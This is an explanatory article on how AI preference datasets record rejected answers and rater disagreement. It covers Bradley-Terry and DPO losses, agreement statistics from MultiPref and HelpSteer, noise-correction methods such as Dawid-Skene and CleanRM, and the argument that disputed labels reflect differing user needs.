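# How to read rejected answers and rater disagreement in AI preference data

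## What a preference dataset records when an answer is rejected

Preference data record how people compared an AI system's answers to the same prompt. Developers of chat assistants use these data late in training, after a language model has learned to predict text from a large body of writing. By then the model can answer a question in many ways, good and bad, and training on the comparisons pushes it toward the answers people prefer. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

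*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained language models to follow instructions in three steps. First, contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. Next, they ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each prompt. The team split each ranking into pairwise comparisons and used them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Finally, the language model produced new answers, and training adjusted it toward those that scored high.

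So the preferences of raters (the people who judge the answers, often called annotators or labellers) affect this last step only through the score, which is based on comparisons where one answer wins and the other counts as rejected. Raters disagree about a large share of these comparisons, and what a rejection means in those cases is disputed.

### From two answers to one label

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label that marks one answer as preferred. The prompts often come from real users. In *HelpSteer2*, a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe a dataset of the same name, with over 95% of its prompts taken from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. They kept only the users' side and collected two new answers to each prompt from two different sources. A rater in such a project judges answers to somebody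 else's question. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) instead had crowdworkers hold the conversations themselves. The worker typed a message, saw two replies and picked the one to continue with.

Projects also give raters different options. Anthropic's interface let workers mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but the team dropped every comparison with the weakest mark and weighted the rest equally, so the data contained no ties. In MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, raters could prefer one answer clearly, prefer it slightly, or call a tie. HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer separately, and the preference is the difference between the two scores. Raters for NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues,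 2025), chose among six steps, ranging from "much better" on one side to "much better" on the other. They couldn't call a tie, but they could declare both answers invalid. They were also asked to justify their choice in one or two sentences, which is unusual.

The strength of a recorded preference seems to depend partly on who runs the project. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one contractor supplied the raters for general, science and coding prompts, and their combined verdicts cluster around "better" for one answer or the other. A different contractor supplied the multilingual raters, whose verdicts cluster around the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first contractor trained its raters to give firmer judgments, but they add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the answers more similar in quality.

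When several raters judge the same pair, the standard way to combine their verdicts into one label is a majority vote, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Diverging Preferences*, a study of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the team instead kept the three raters who agreed most with one another, averaged their scores and rounded the result. If the result was zero, the team kept the pair in the published data but did not use it to train the reward model. If even those three raters were more than two steps apart, the team removed the pair from the dataset.

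Preference datasets usually don't show where raters disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor judge most comparisons, to limit costs. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), a position paper on label variation, the major public preference datasets either have one rater per item or publish only a consensus label. HelpSteer2 is a partial exception, since its makers later released the individual judgments.

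The finished entry labels one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. These labels only compare the two answers, so an excellent answer may be rejected in favor of a slightly better one, and a wrong answer may be chosen over a worse one. The entry also doesn't record why the rater rejected an answer. It looks the same whether the rater found the answer too long, spotted a false claim in it, or clicked the wrong button.

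The mark also depends on the question raters were asked. For half of its project, Anthropic asked workers to provoke the model into bad behaviour and pick the *more harmful* of two replies, so the reply they picked was the one training should teach the model to avoid. Bai and colleagues later regretted this choice, because the data showed the model what not to do but gave it almost no examples of a good reply to a harmful request.

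### The formulas that turn labels into training

To get from labels to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rate sports teams from their wins and losses. It gives each answer a score $r$ and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

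Equal scores give a probability of one half. Turned round, the formula gives the score gap that fits an observed share of votes, namely the logarithm of the odds:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln \frac{P}{1-P}$$

Suppose three of four raters pick A. The odds are three to one, and the gap that fits them best is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. Training finds this gap by minimising a loss, a number that is large when the model gives low probability to the raters' choices. The loss for a single judgment is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function in the first formula. For all four judgments and a gap of $d$, the total loss is $-3\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)$, which is smallest where $\sigma(d) = 3/4$, or $d = \ln 3$.

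If the developers take a majority vote first, they discard the one dissenting judgment, and the pair contributes a single term, $-\log\sigma(d)$, the same as a unanimous pair. This term keeps shrinking as the gap $d$ grows, so no finite gap is best for the pair taken alone.

The Bradley-Terry formula shares several of the label's limits. It uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing, as Wang and colleagues point out in the HelpSteer2 paper. A low score therefore means only that an answer did worse than other answers to the same prompt, not that it is bad. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) criticizes Bradley-Terry for giving the probability that one answer beats another but not how much better it is. Three raters who slightly prefer A produce the same score difference, 1.10, as three who strongly prefer it.

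For disputed pairs (pairs on which raters favoured different answers), the model's most important limit is that it gives each answer one score, the same for every rater. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) still states the model in this form, with a single "latent true reward function" behind human preferences. A 0.75 probability of preferring A may come from raters who each pick A three times in four, or from a population in which three quarters always prefer A and one quarter always prefer B. The fitted gap between the two scores is 1.10 in both cases.

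A newer method does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the scores, and *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) counts their method (DPO for short) among the most widely used. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

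Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer sets. The first fraction is the factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability of the chosen answer, and the second is the same factor for the rejected answer. The goal is to make the first exceed the second. The two fractions correspond to $r_A$ and $r_B$ in the Bradley-Terry formula.

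If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the score gap is $0.1 \times \ln 4$, or about 0.14. That corresponds to a 53% chance that a rater prefers the chosen answer. To match three votes out of four, the ratio between the two changes, here 4, would have to be $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so over an answer of a hundred words this ratio comes to only about 12% per word.

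### How often raters disagree

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters make the same choice. It should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If the only options are A and B, two raters choosing at random agree half the time, so 73% agreement is just under halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Cohen's kappa builds the baseline in. It is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce, given how often each of them uses each reply. On a graded scale the usual choice is the quadratic-weighted version, in which a disagreement costs the square of its distance:

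$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of cases in which one rater gave mark $i$ and the other gave mark $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two had marked independently. A disagreement between marks 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1. When raters choose between two options and each is chosen half the time, 73% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46, and 63% corresponds to 0.26.

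Papers still quote the early laboratory figures for rater agreement, though they are dated and come from small groups of raters and much weaker models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) reports that raters comparing summaries, rather than chat answers, agreed with one another 72% of the time. The researchers agreed on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons, but on about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement among the contractors who produced their training data, and 77.3% among a second group that had not gone through the screening test.

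Bai and colleagues report about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers, rather than among the crowdworkers. The figure is based on a sample of about 320 comparisons, which the team suspected was unrepresentative. They called the result poor, while Ouyang and colleagues called theirs, which was about ten points higher, "quite high".

For disagreement on individual pairs, the best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who obtained the separate judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

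| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | about 10,000 | about 12,000, before filtering |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Rater's task | pick a side (clearly or slightly) or call a tie | score each answer from 1 to 5 |
| Pool of raters | 189, from the platform Prolific | roughly 1,000 in the US, from the contractor Scale AI |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Clear preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
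| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

*ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models from the strength of preferences, reports that two of the four raters on each MultiPref pair were experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field, and the other two were crowdworkers. It also reports that about 26% of the individual judgments are ties, and it counts 227 raters, not 189. In HelpSteer2, three people first scored each answer, and two more scored it if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points.

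Zhang and colleagues count a pair as diverging if its raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a clear preference. The 39% and the 24% therefore exclude pairs on which the opposing preferences were all slight. For HelpSteer2, they had to derive the preferences from each rater's scores for the two answers, treating a one-point difference as slight and anything larger as clear. A stricter count includes only pairs on which some raters clearly preferred one answer and others clearly preferred the other, and on that count HelpSteer2 is the more divided dataset. The headline figures don't show that either group of raters was better at the job.

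The share of pairs that show disagreement also depends on how many raters judge each pair. Suppose each rater independently picks the more popular answer 85% of the time on every pair. Two raters will then agree on 74.5% of pairs, close to OpenAI's old figure. With four raters, at least one will dissent on 48% of pairs. A dataset in which two raters agree about three quarters of the time can therefore also be one in which nearly half of all pairs are disputed.

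Some papers report much higher agreement, mostly because of what the dataset's makers removed. In the HelpSteer2 paper, the kappa for helpfulness scores starts at 0.465. It rises to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines, dropped raters it did not trust and kept only the three most similar scores for each answer. It reaches 0.791 after the team also removed the samples on which raters still differed by more than two points, about a tenth of the total. By then, about half of all the judgments had been removed. HelpSteer3-Preference reports a kappa of 0.890 across more than 40,000 pairs, again after outlying judgments and strongly disputed pairs were removed, so the figure describes the pairs on which people agreed. Wang and colleagues give two possible explanations for the excluded pairs, that the task was too subjective or that the raters had missed something important, but the filter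 does not distinguish between them.

Other recent figures look more like the unfiltered ones. The raters for *RMB* (2024), a test set for reward models, were university students who worked from a list of points to consider for each prompt. They agreed 70% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 86% of the time on which was more harmless. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers scored single answers for how well an assistant supports its user's control over decisions. Agreement between each person's scores and the average of the others' was 0.320 on a coefficient (alpha) where 1 is perfect agreement. This figure isn't directly comparable with the others because the task didn't involve pairs, but it gives little reason to think that only the early datasets had disagreement.

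### A gold or a silver necklace

One prompt in MultiPref is about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first answer is 356 words long and goes through a numbered list of factors, beginning with style. The second is 53 words long and says the choice depends on individual taste. Zhang and colleagues give the pair as an example of disagreement over length, one of ten causes of disagreement in their classification.

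Suppose the four raters split two to two. If the developers train on all four judgments, the fitted score gap for this pair is zero. If they take a majority vote, neither answer wins, and they will probably drop the pair as a tie. If they can afford only one rater per pair, which answer the dataset records as rejected depends on which rater they happened to assign, and the entry looks the same as one on which everybody agreed.

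The researchers who study such splits explain them in four ways, which may each be true of different pairs in the same dataset:

- Some of the raters made a mistake, perhaps because they skimmed the long answer or clicked without much thought, and a more careful look would bring most people to the same side.
- Nobody made a mistake, because people want different things from an assistant, and the answer that two raters rejected is the better one for another kind of user.
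- The comparison left something out, such as who the gift was for or how much advice the person wanted, and raters who knew these facts would largely have agreed.
- Some of the raters had no settled preference between the two answers and produced one on the spot because the task required it.

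## The view that disagreement is mostly rater error

People who hold the error view think that every pair has one true preference, which the developer has to infer from several raters' unreliable reports. They treat disagreement as label noise, meaning that it comes from slips, inattention or chance and carries no information about what different people want. For example, the long answer about necklaces might be the better one, and the two raters who rejected it might have only skimmed it. People who hold this view think most disputed pairs are like that.

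This view is plausible because raters read long answers to other people's questions, and many pairs contain a mistake that a careful reader would catch. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to reschedule something for 10 AM, where one of the two replies changes the time to 2 PM. A rater who prefers that reply has almost certainly missed the change.

Disagreement also tends to shrink when people take more care. OpenAI's researchers agreed far more often on hard summary comparisons after discussing them, and clearer guidelines were among the changes that raised agreement in HelpSteer2. If raters had disagreed only because they wanted different things, discussion and clearer instructions should have changed less. This evidence isn't conclusive, since people may defer to colleagues in a discussion, and guidelines may teach raters to apply the developer's taste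 instead of their own.

A high rate of disagreement does not refute the error view either, because raters can disagree often even when every pair has a right answer and they are fairly good at finding it. Suppose four raters judge every pair, and each independently picks the better answer 80% of the time. All four agree with probability $0.8^4 + 0.2^4$, or 41%, so there is some disagreement on 59% of pairs. They split two to two with probability $6 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2^2$, or 15%, but a majority picks the worse answer on fewer than 3% of pairs.

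The calculation depends on raters making their mistakes independently. If hurried raters all tend to favour the longer answer, they will make the same mistake on the same pairs, and some unanimous labels will be wrong too. Anyone who attributes disagreement to rater error should therefore also suspect errors where raters agree.

### Weighting raters by their reliability

A majority vote counts every rater equally, which wastes information if some raters are much better than others. Suppose three raters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The best rater votes for answer A and the other two vote for B. If A and B were equally likely to be better before anyone voted, the probability that A is better is

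$$P(A \mid \text{votes}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \;+\; 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.144}{0.180} = 0.8$$

The numerator is the chance of seeing these votes if A is better, meaning the first rater was right and the other two were wrong. The second term in the denominator is the chance of seeing them if B is better. So there is an 80% probability that A is better, even though the majority chose B. It would take six raters with 60% accuracy, all voting for B, to outweigh the first rater.

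In practice nobody knows the raters' accuracies, because nobody knows the true preferences. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates both together. It starts from a rough guess at the true preferences, such as the majority votes, and counts how often each rater matched them. It then uses those accuracies to recalculate the probability of each true preference, as in the example above, and uses the new probabilities to re-estimate the accuracies. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing. No round makes the observed votes less probable under the model, but the method can settle on estimates that make the votes less probable than other estimates would.

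The full method replaces the single accuracy score with a table for each rater, called a confusion matrix. The table gives the probability of each vote for each true preference, so it can represent a rater who calls a tie whenever the choice is hard. Both versions in effect measure a rater's reliability by her agreement with the other raters, giving more weight to those who agree with the rest.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied this method to MultiPref and to the individual judgments behind HelpSteer2. They reduced every judgment to A, B or a tie, estimated the raters' confusion matrices, and labelled each pair with its most probable true preference. They dropped the pairs labelled as ties and trained on the rest with a version of DPO that weights each pair according to how far the reliable raters agreed.

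The weighting is mild. With the scaling constant in the formula set to 1, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one split among equally reliable raters has 0.59, and an even split has 0.50. The pair with votes A, B, B would enter training with A as the chosen answer, but with a weight of only about 0.51. Its weight is low because the weighting step counts each vote in direct proportion to the rater's reliability, which leaves the two sides almost even.

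The results are mostly modest. The Arena-Hard benchmark compares a model's answers to difficult user requests with those of an older GPT-4 model. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on MultiPref, had a win rate of 43.7% after ordinary DPO and 46.6% with the new method. A Qwen model of similar size fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, the new method raised the score of the Llama model trained on HelpSteer2 from 29.0% to 29.4%, but the model had scored 31.6% before any of this training.

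Part of the gain on MultiPref may come from removing doubtful pairs rather than from identifying good raters. The share of pairs that count as ties rose from 12% under a simple vote to 29% under the new method, and these ties were all removed from the training set. Huang and colleagues also tried dropping only the pairs on which raters reported the least confidence. This raised the Llama model's Arena-Hard score to 45.2%, a gain about half as large as the full method's, but lowered its raw AlpacaEval score.

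Huang and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with the HelpSteer2 results. The dataset doesn't identify its raters, so they treated each position in the list of judgments as if it were one person. This gave them six "raters" for a pool of roughly a thousand people. They found systematic differences between the six positions and argue that these are still useful, but the estimates can't show which individuals were reliable.

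### Correcting the loss for flipped labels

Dawid and Skene's method needs several judgments per pair, but many preference datasets have only one. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) makes the simpler assumption that every label has the same probability $\varepsilon < 1/2$ of being the reverse of the true preference.

Let $L(w,l)$ be the ordinary DPO loss when the data list $w$ as chosen and $l$ as rejected, and $L(l,w)$ the loss with the two answers swapped. The goal is a corrected loss $\hat{L}$ that, averaged over possible flips, equals the ordinary loss on the true label. Whichever of the two answers is truly better, this has to hold, which gives two equations:

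$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat{L}(w,l) + \varepsilon\,\hat{L}(l,w) = L(w,l)$$

$$\varepsilon\,\hat{L}(w,l) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\hat{L}(l,w) = L(l,w)$$

Multiplying the first by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, removes $\hat{L}(l,w)$ and leaves

$$\hat{L}(w,l) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With a flip probability of 20%, this is 1.33 times the ordinary loss minus 0.33 times the swapped loss.

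Label smoothing, an older remedy, adds the same two losses instead of subtracting one from the other: $(1-\varepsilon)L(w,l) + \varepsilon L(l,w)$. If $d$ is the score gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, the swapped loss equals the ordinary loss plus $d$. Label smoothing therefore adds $\varepsilon d$ to the ordinary loss, which keeps the gap small. The corrected loss subtracts $\varepsilon d/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which makes the gap larger.

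Suppose people truly prefer A with probability 90%, and 20% of the labels are flipped. A will then win 74% of the time in the data ($0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2$). Given many such labels, ordinary training fits 74%, label smoothing fits 64%, and the corrected loss recovers the true 90%. Smoothing therefore makes the estimate worse than ordinary training does. It still helps when each pair has only one label, because it stops the model from becoming extremely confident in a label that may be wrong. The corrected loss doesn't prevent this on a single pair, because it keeps falling as the gap between the model's scores for the two answers grows. It depends on similar pairs with opposite labels to limit that gap.

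The correction also requires more data. The bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove on the trained model's error grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. This factor is 1.7 at a flip rate of 20% and 5 at 40%. Because the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, a developer with 40% flipped labels would need 25 times as many pairs to get the same guarantee as with no flipped labels. The theory assumes the developer knows the flip rate. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose it by trying several values and checking the results on held-out data.

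In tests that added flipped preference labels to film-review data and to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, ordinary DPO got noticeably worse at high flip rates. The corrected loss held up better than both ordinary DPO and label smoothing.

Random flips do limited harm, so a developer may not need to correct for them much. In the example above, they reduced A's lead from 90% to 74%, but A stayed ahead. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. They trained reward models on HelpSteer2's graded preferences, which run from −3 to +3, after corrupting a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the labels. They either moved each corrupted label one step up or down the scale or replaced it with a random one. They then scored the models on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher.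 Guessing scores about 0.5.

| Labels corrupted | One-step shifts | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

The one-step shifts made little difference, which isn't very surprising, because moving a label one step can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. Replacing half of the labels at random reverses only about a fifth of the preferences, because three of the seven possible labels still favour the right answer.

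Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance at 25% random corruption matches the clean baseline. That holds for a second benchmark, RM-Bench, where the score went from 0.654 to 0.655, but the RewardBench score fell by four points. Some of that drop may be chance, since the scores in the shift column also vary by almost four points without a clear trend. Still, the test supports an important part of the error view, which is that a reward model can learn a lot from data with many random mistakes.

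### Removing doubtful pairs

Developers who have several judgments per pair often discard the pairs on which raters disagreed most. NVIDIA's team did this with HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3-Preference.

If raters err at random, filtering works as intended, and its effects are easy to calculate. With four raters who are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote that drops even splits keeps 85% of the pairs, and 3.2% of those have the wrong label. Keeping only the unanimous pairs cuts the share of wrong labels to 0.4%, but leaves only 41% of the data. A few percent of random errors seem to do a reward model little harm, so it isn't obvious that the cleaner labels make up for the lost data. The case for filtering is weaker still if raters make more mistakes on difficult pairs, because the filter would then remove the examples from which a model has most to learn.

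Assuming one flip rate for the whole dataset is too simple, because the noise depends on the item. Few raters will overlook a refusal to answer, but two reasonable replies that differ in emphasis may divide them evenly. A method that allows for this has to estimate an error rate for each item, usually from a single label.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for rater errors by comparing each label with those of similar answers. Its method, SelectiveRM, scores single answers rather than pairs. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching one set of points to another with the least total mismatch. One set is the answers with their recorded labels, and the other is the same answers with the labels the reward model predicts. The mismatch is large if the two texts differ in meaning or the two labels conflict.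 SelectiveRM matches only a fixed share of the data and leaves out whatever would add the most mismatch. If a rater marked an answer as bad but similar answers are marked as good, that answer will probably be left out of that round of training.

To decide how much to leave out, Pan and colleagues estimated the noise in each dataset with Cleanlab, a software library that flags labels likely to be wrong. They report the share of flagged samples in five well-known datasets:

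| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | people | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | people | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | people | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The table mainly shows how predictable the labels are, not measured error rates, because Cleanlab flags a label when a trained classifier confidently predicts a different one. Pan and colleagues don't report asking people to check the flagged samples. The two highest figures, for HH-RLHF and SHP, may also result from the format of the data. Both datasets consist of comparisons, so a method that looks at one answer at a time probably has to treat "chosen" as good and "rejected" as bad. But a rejected answer can be excellent, and if the classifier confidently predicts "good" for it, Cleanlab would flag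 a correct label.

Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM on the three datasets with the lowest estimates and treated the original labels as correct. They flipped 20% of the training labels, then measured how well the reward model predicted the unaltered test labels. They used $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On HelpSteer, $R^2$ was 0.087 with ordinary training, 0.275 with the best competing method and 0.308 with SelectiveRM. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the figures were 0.642, 0.752 and 0.772.

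### Calibrating on a trusted sample

SelectiveRM has to infer which labels are wrong from the labels themselves. Labels alone generally don't determine an error rate for each item, so *CleanRM*, a later paper from much the same team, assumes that the developer also has a small set of clean labels, for example from an expert audit of some of the data.

CleanRM first trains a small network to predict two error rates for each answer, namely the chance that raters mark it as bad when it is good ($\mu$) and the chance that they mark it as good when it is bad ($\nu$). These rates turn each recorded label $r$, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into an estimate of the true one:

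$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}$$

The network adjusts its predicted rates until the corrected labels resemble the clean ones on similar answers, with resemblance again measured by optimal transport. The reward model then trains on the previous method's corrected loss for flipped labels, modified to use the two predicted rates for each answer instead of a single $\varepsilon$.

Pan and colleagues set aside 5% of the training data as the clean sample and corrupted the rest, using another reward model to decide how likely each label was to flip. On HelpSteer, ordinary training gave an $R^2$ of −0.187, worse than always predicting the average. The best competing method reached 0.291 and CleanRM reached 0.343. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the corresponding figures were 0.652, 0.771 and 0.803. On each dataset, however, several competitors had a lower average absolute error than CleanRM.

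Estimating a separate error rate for each item seems to matter most. When Pan and colleagues used one error rate for the whole dataset instead, the result on HelpSteer dropped from 0.343 to 0.100. They had designed the noise in this test to vary by item, so the comparison shows that the method can exploit such variation where it exists. How much real rater error varies from item to item is still an open question.

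### Minority needs counted as noise

All these methods define an error as a departure from a single ordering of the answers. The main objection to the error view is that people with unusual needs also depart from that ordering without making a mistake.

If a fifth of the labels were flipped on the pair where A received 74% of the votes, the corrected loss rightly recovers a true preference of 90% for A. But if nobody made a mistake and 26% of people prefer B, the same calculation shrinks the estimated size of that group to 10%. A developer who mistakes real disagreement for error therefore ends up with a more lopsided picture of what people want than the raw votes gave.

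Estimating reliability can have a similar effect on individual raters. Suppose 70% of a rater's pairs depend on facts, and she always gets these right. The other 30% depend on length, and she always prefers the short answer where most others prefer the long one. Dawid and Skene's method would put her accuracy at about 70% and give all her votes less weight, including those on facts. SelectiveRM would tend to drop her preferences for short answers, because they conflict with the labels on similar texts. Pan and colleagues concede that their method could fail if wrong labels followed a consistent pattern. It has the same weakness with correct labels from a consistent minority.

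Huang and colleagues anticipate some of this. They write that their "true preference" isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer and is better understood as a statistical summary of conflicting judgments. This defence is partly reasonable, because a model with no information about its user still has to answer, and the answer most people prefer is a sensible default. But that doesn't make the raters who preferred the other answer unreliable, and the method still scores them as if they were.

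A small trusted sample may be able to settle which departures are errors, but an example in *CleanRM* suggests that this depends on who supplies the sample. In the example, two replies are both appropriate, but one offers practical help and the other emphasises empathy. Pan and colleagues say that neither quality is always more important. They then suppose that the true preference is for the practical reply, which makes raters who value emotional support a source of noise.

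Suppose 70% of users prefer the practical reply, 30% prefer the empathetic one, and the raters report this accurately. If the experts who audit the data all favour practical help, they will choose the practical reply every time in the trusted sample. The estimated error rate for such cases will be 30%, and the correction will raise support for the practical reply from 70% to $(0.7 - 0.3)/(1 - 0.6)$, or 100%. If an equally careful cross-section of users labels the sample instead, they will choose the empathetic reply about 30% of the time, the estimated error rate will be close to zero, and the corrected support will stay at about 70%.

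The CleanRM experiments can't settle this, because the team treated the original labels as true and introduced every error itself. A more informative test would have several auditors with different needs label the trusted sample separately. If they all agree, as they surely would about the 10 AM request, a rater who disagrees with them has probably made a mistake. But the developer has no clean label to calibrate against for items on which the auditors disagree.

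## The view that a rejected answer suits a different user

On this view, a label records what one rater, or most of the raters, preferred, and other people may reasonably want the rejected answer. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about taking brownies to a cake sale. Most people prefer the more direct of two answers, but the rejected answer also covers how to package the brownies, which a practical person might find more useful. If a developer trains on the label alone, the model learns to leave the packaging out for everyone.

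Xu and colleagues call such differences "human label variation" and distinguish them from errors, which are made for invalid reasons and become rarer with better training or clearer guidelines. Variation comes from ambiguity in the task and differences between people, and they think developers can't remove it and shouldn't try. They want datasets to preserve it for its own sake, not only because it can improve a model's performance.

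The idea is older than chat assistants. In a task called natural language inference, people judge whether one sentence follows from another. Xu and colleagues cite a case in which 100 people judged whether advances in electronics come in waves, given that technological advances generally do. Of these, 82 thought the claim followed, 17 thought it neither followed nor conflicted, and one saw a contradiction. The 17 have a defensible reading, since a general rule about technology might not hold for electronics. The vote for a contradiction is probably a mistake, so even an example meant to show legitimate variation seems to contain some error.

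The view combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that most rater disagreement reflects differences in what people want. The second, more ambitious claim is that a developer can work out from a rejected answer what kind of person would want it.

### Ten causes of disagreement

The main evidence that people want different things comes from Zhang and colleagues, who read 100 random disputed pairs from MultiPref and 100 from HelpSteer2. They listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three members of the team then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to measure how much they agreed with each other.

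| Class | Cause | What raters disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | how much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | when and how to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | which piece of writing is more pleasing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | how much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
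| Refusals | Safety | whether the request calls for caution | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | whether the model should call the task impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | whether to do what the user asked | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts, garbled text and other errors | whether an answer has a fault, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

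A pair can have more than one cause, so the columns add up to 161% and 162%, or about 1.6 causes per pair. Length is the most common cause in both datasets. Earlier research found that raters favour longer answers overall, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often differ in how much detail they want.

Some of the examples have no clear right answer. One prompt asks for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, and both answers supply suitable verse. Another asks for an explanation of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics. One answer presents it as a problem for the Copenhagen interpretation, one way of understanding the theory, while the other says more loosely that it shows the absurd consequences of quantum mechanics. Which explanation is better depends on how much physics the reader knows.

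The mix of causes depends heavily on the prompts. In a fifth of the MultiPref cases, raters disagreed over two refusals, but the coders found no such cases in HelpSteer2. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where workers were trying to provoke the model, so refusals are probably much more common in MultiPref.

The coders agreed with one another moderately well. Cohen's kappa, which counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A version of the alpha coefficient that gives partial credit for overlapping sets was 0.68 and 0.62. This is respectable for a task with ten overlapping categories, but careful readers still often gave different explanations for the same disagreement between raters.

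### What the 75% figure rests on

Zhang and colleagues write that factors such as complexity, length or an underspecified prompt influence more than 75% of disagreements. They conclude that most disagreements result from "individual predilections" rather than rater error. They don't show how they arrived at 75%, but it most likely comes from the last row of the table, where 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases involve errors. That leaves 76% without errors, and the equivalent figure for MultiPref is 86%. Xu and colleagues seem to read it this way, since they cite the study as showing that pure rater error accounts for fewer than 25% of the cases.

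The last row covers faults in the answers, though, not rater error. Some raters may have missed these faults, which is a mistake, but others may have noticed them and thought them unimportant, which isn't. Raters can also make mistakes on pairs in any other row. If someone skims the long answer about necklaces and picks the short one, a coder who looks at the two texts will probably attribute the split to length. The list also has no category for misclicks or inattention. The true share of rater error could therefore be higher or lower than the last row suggests.

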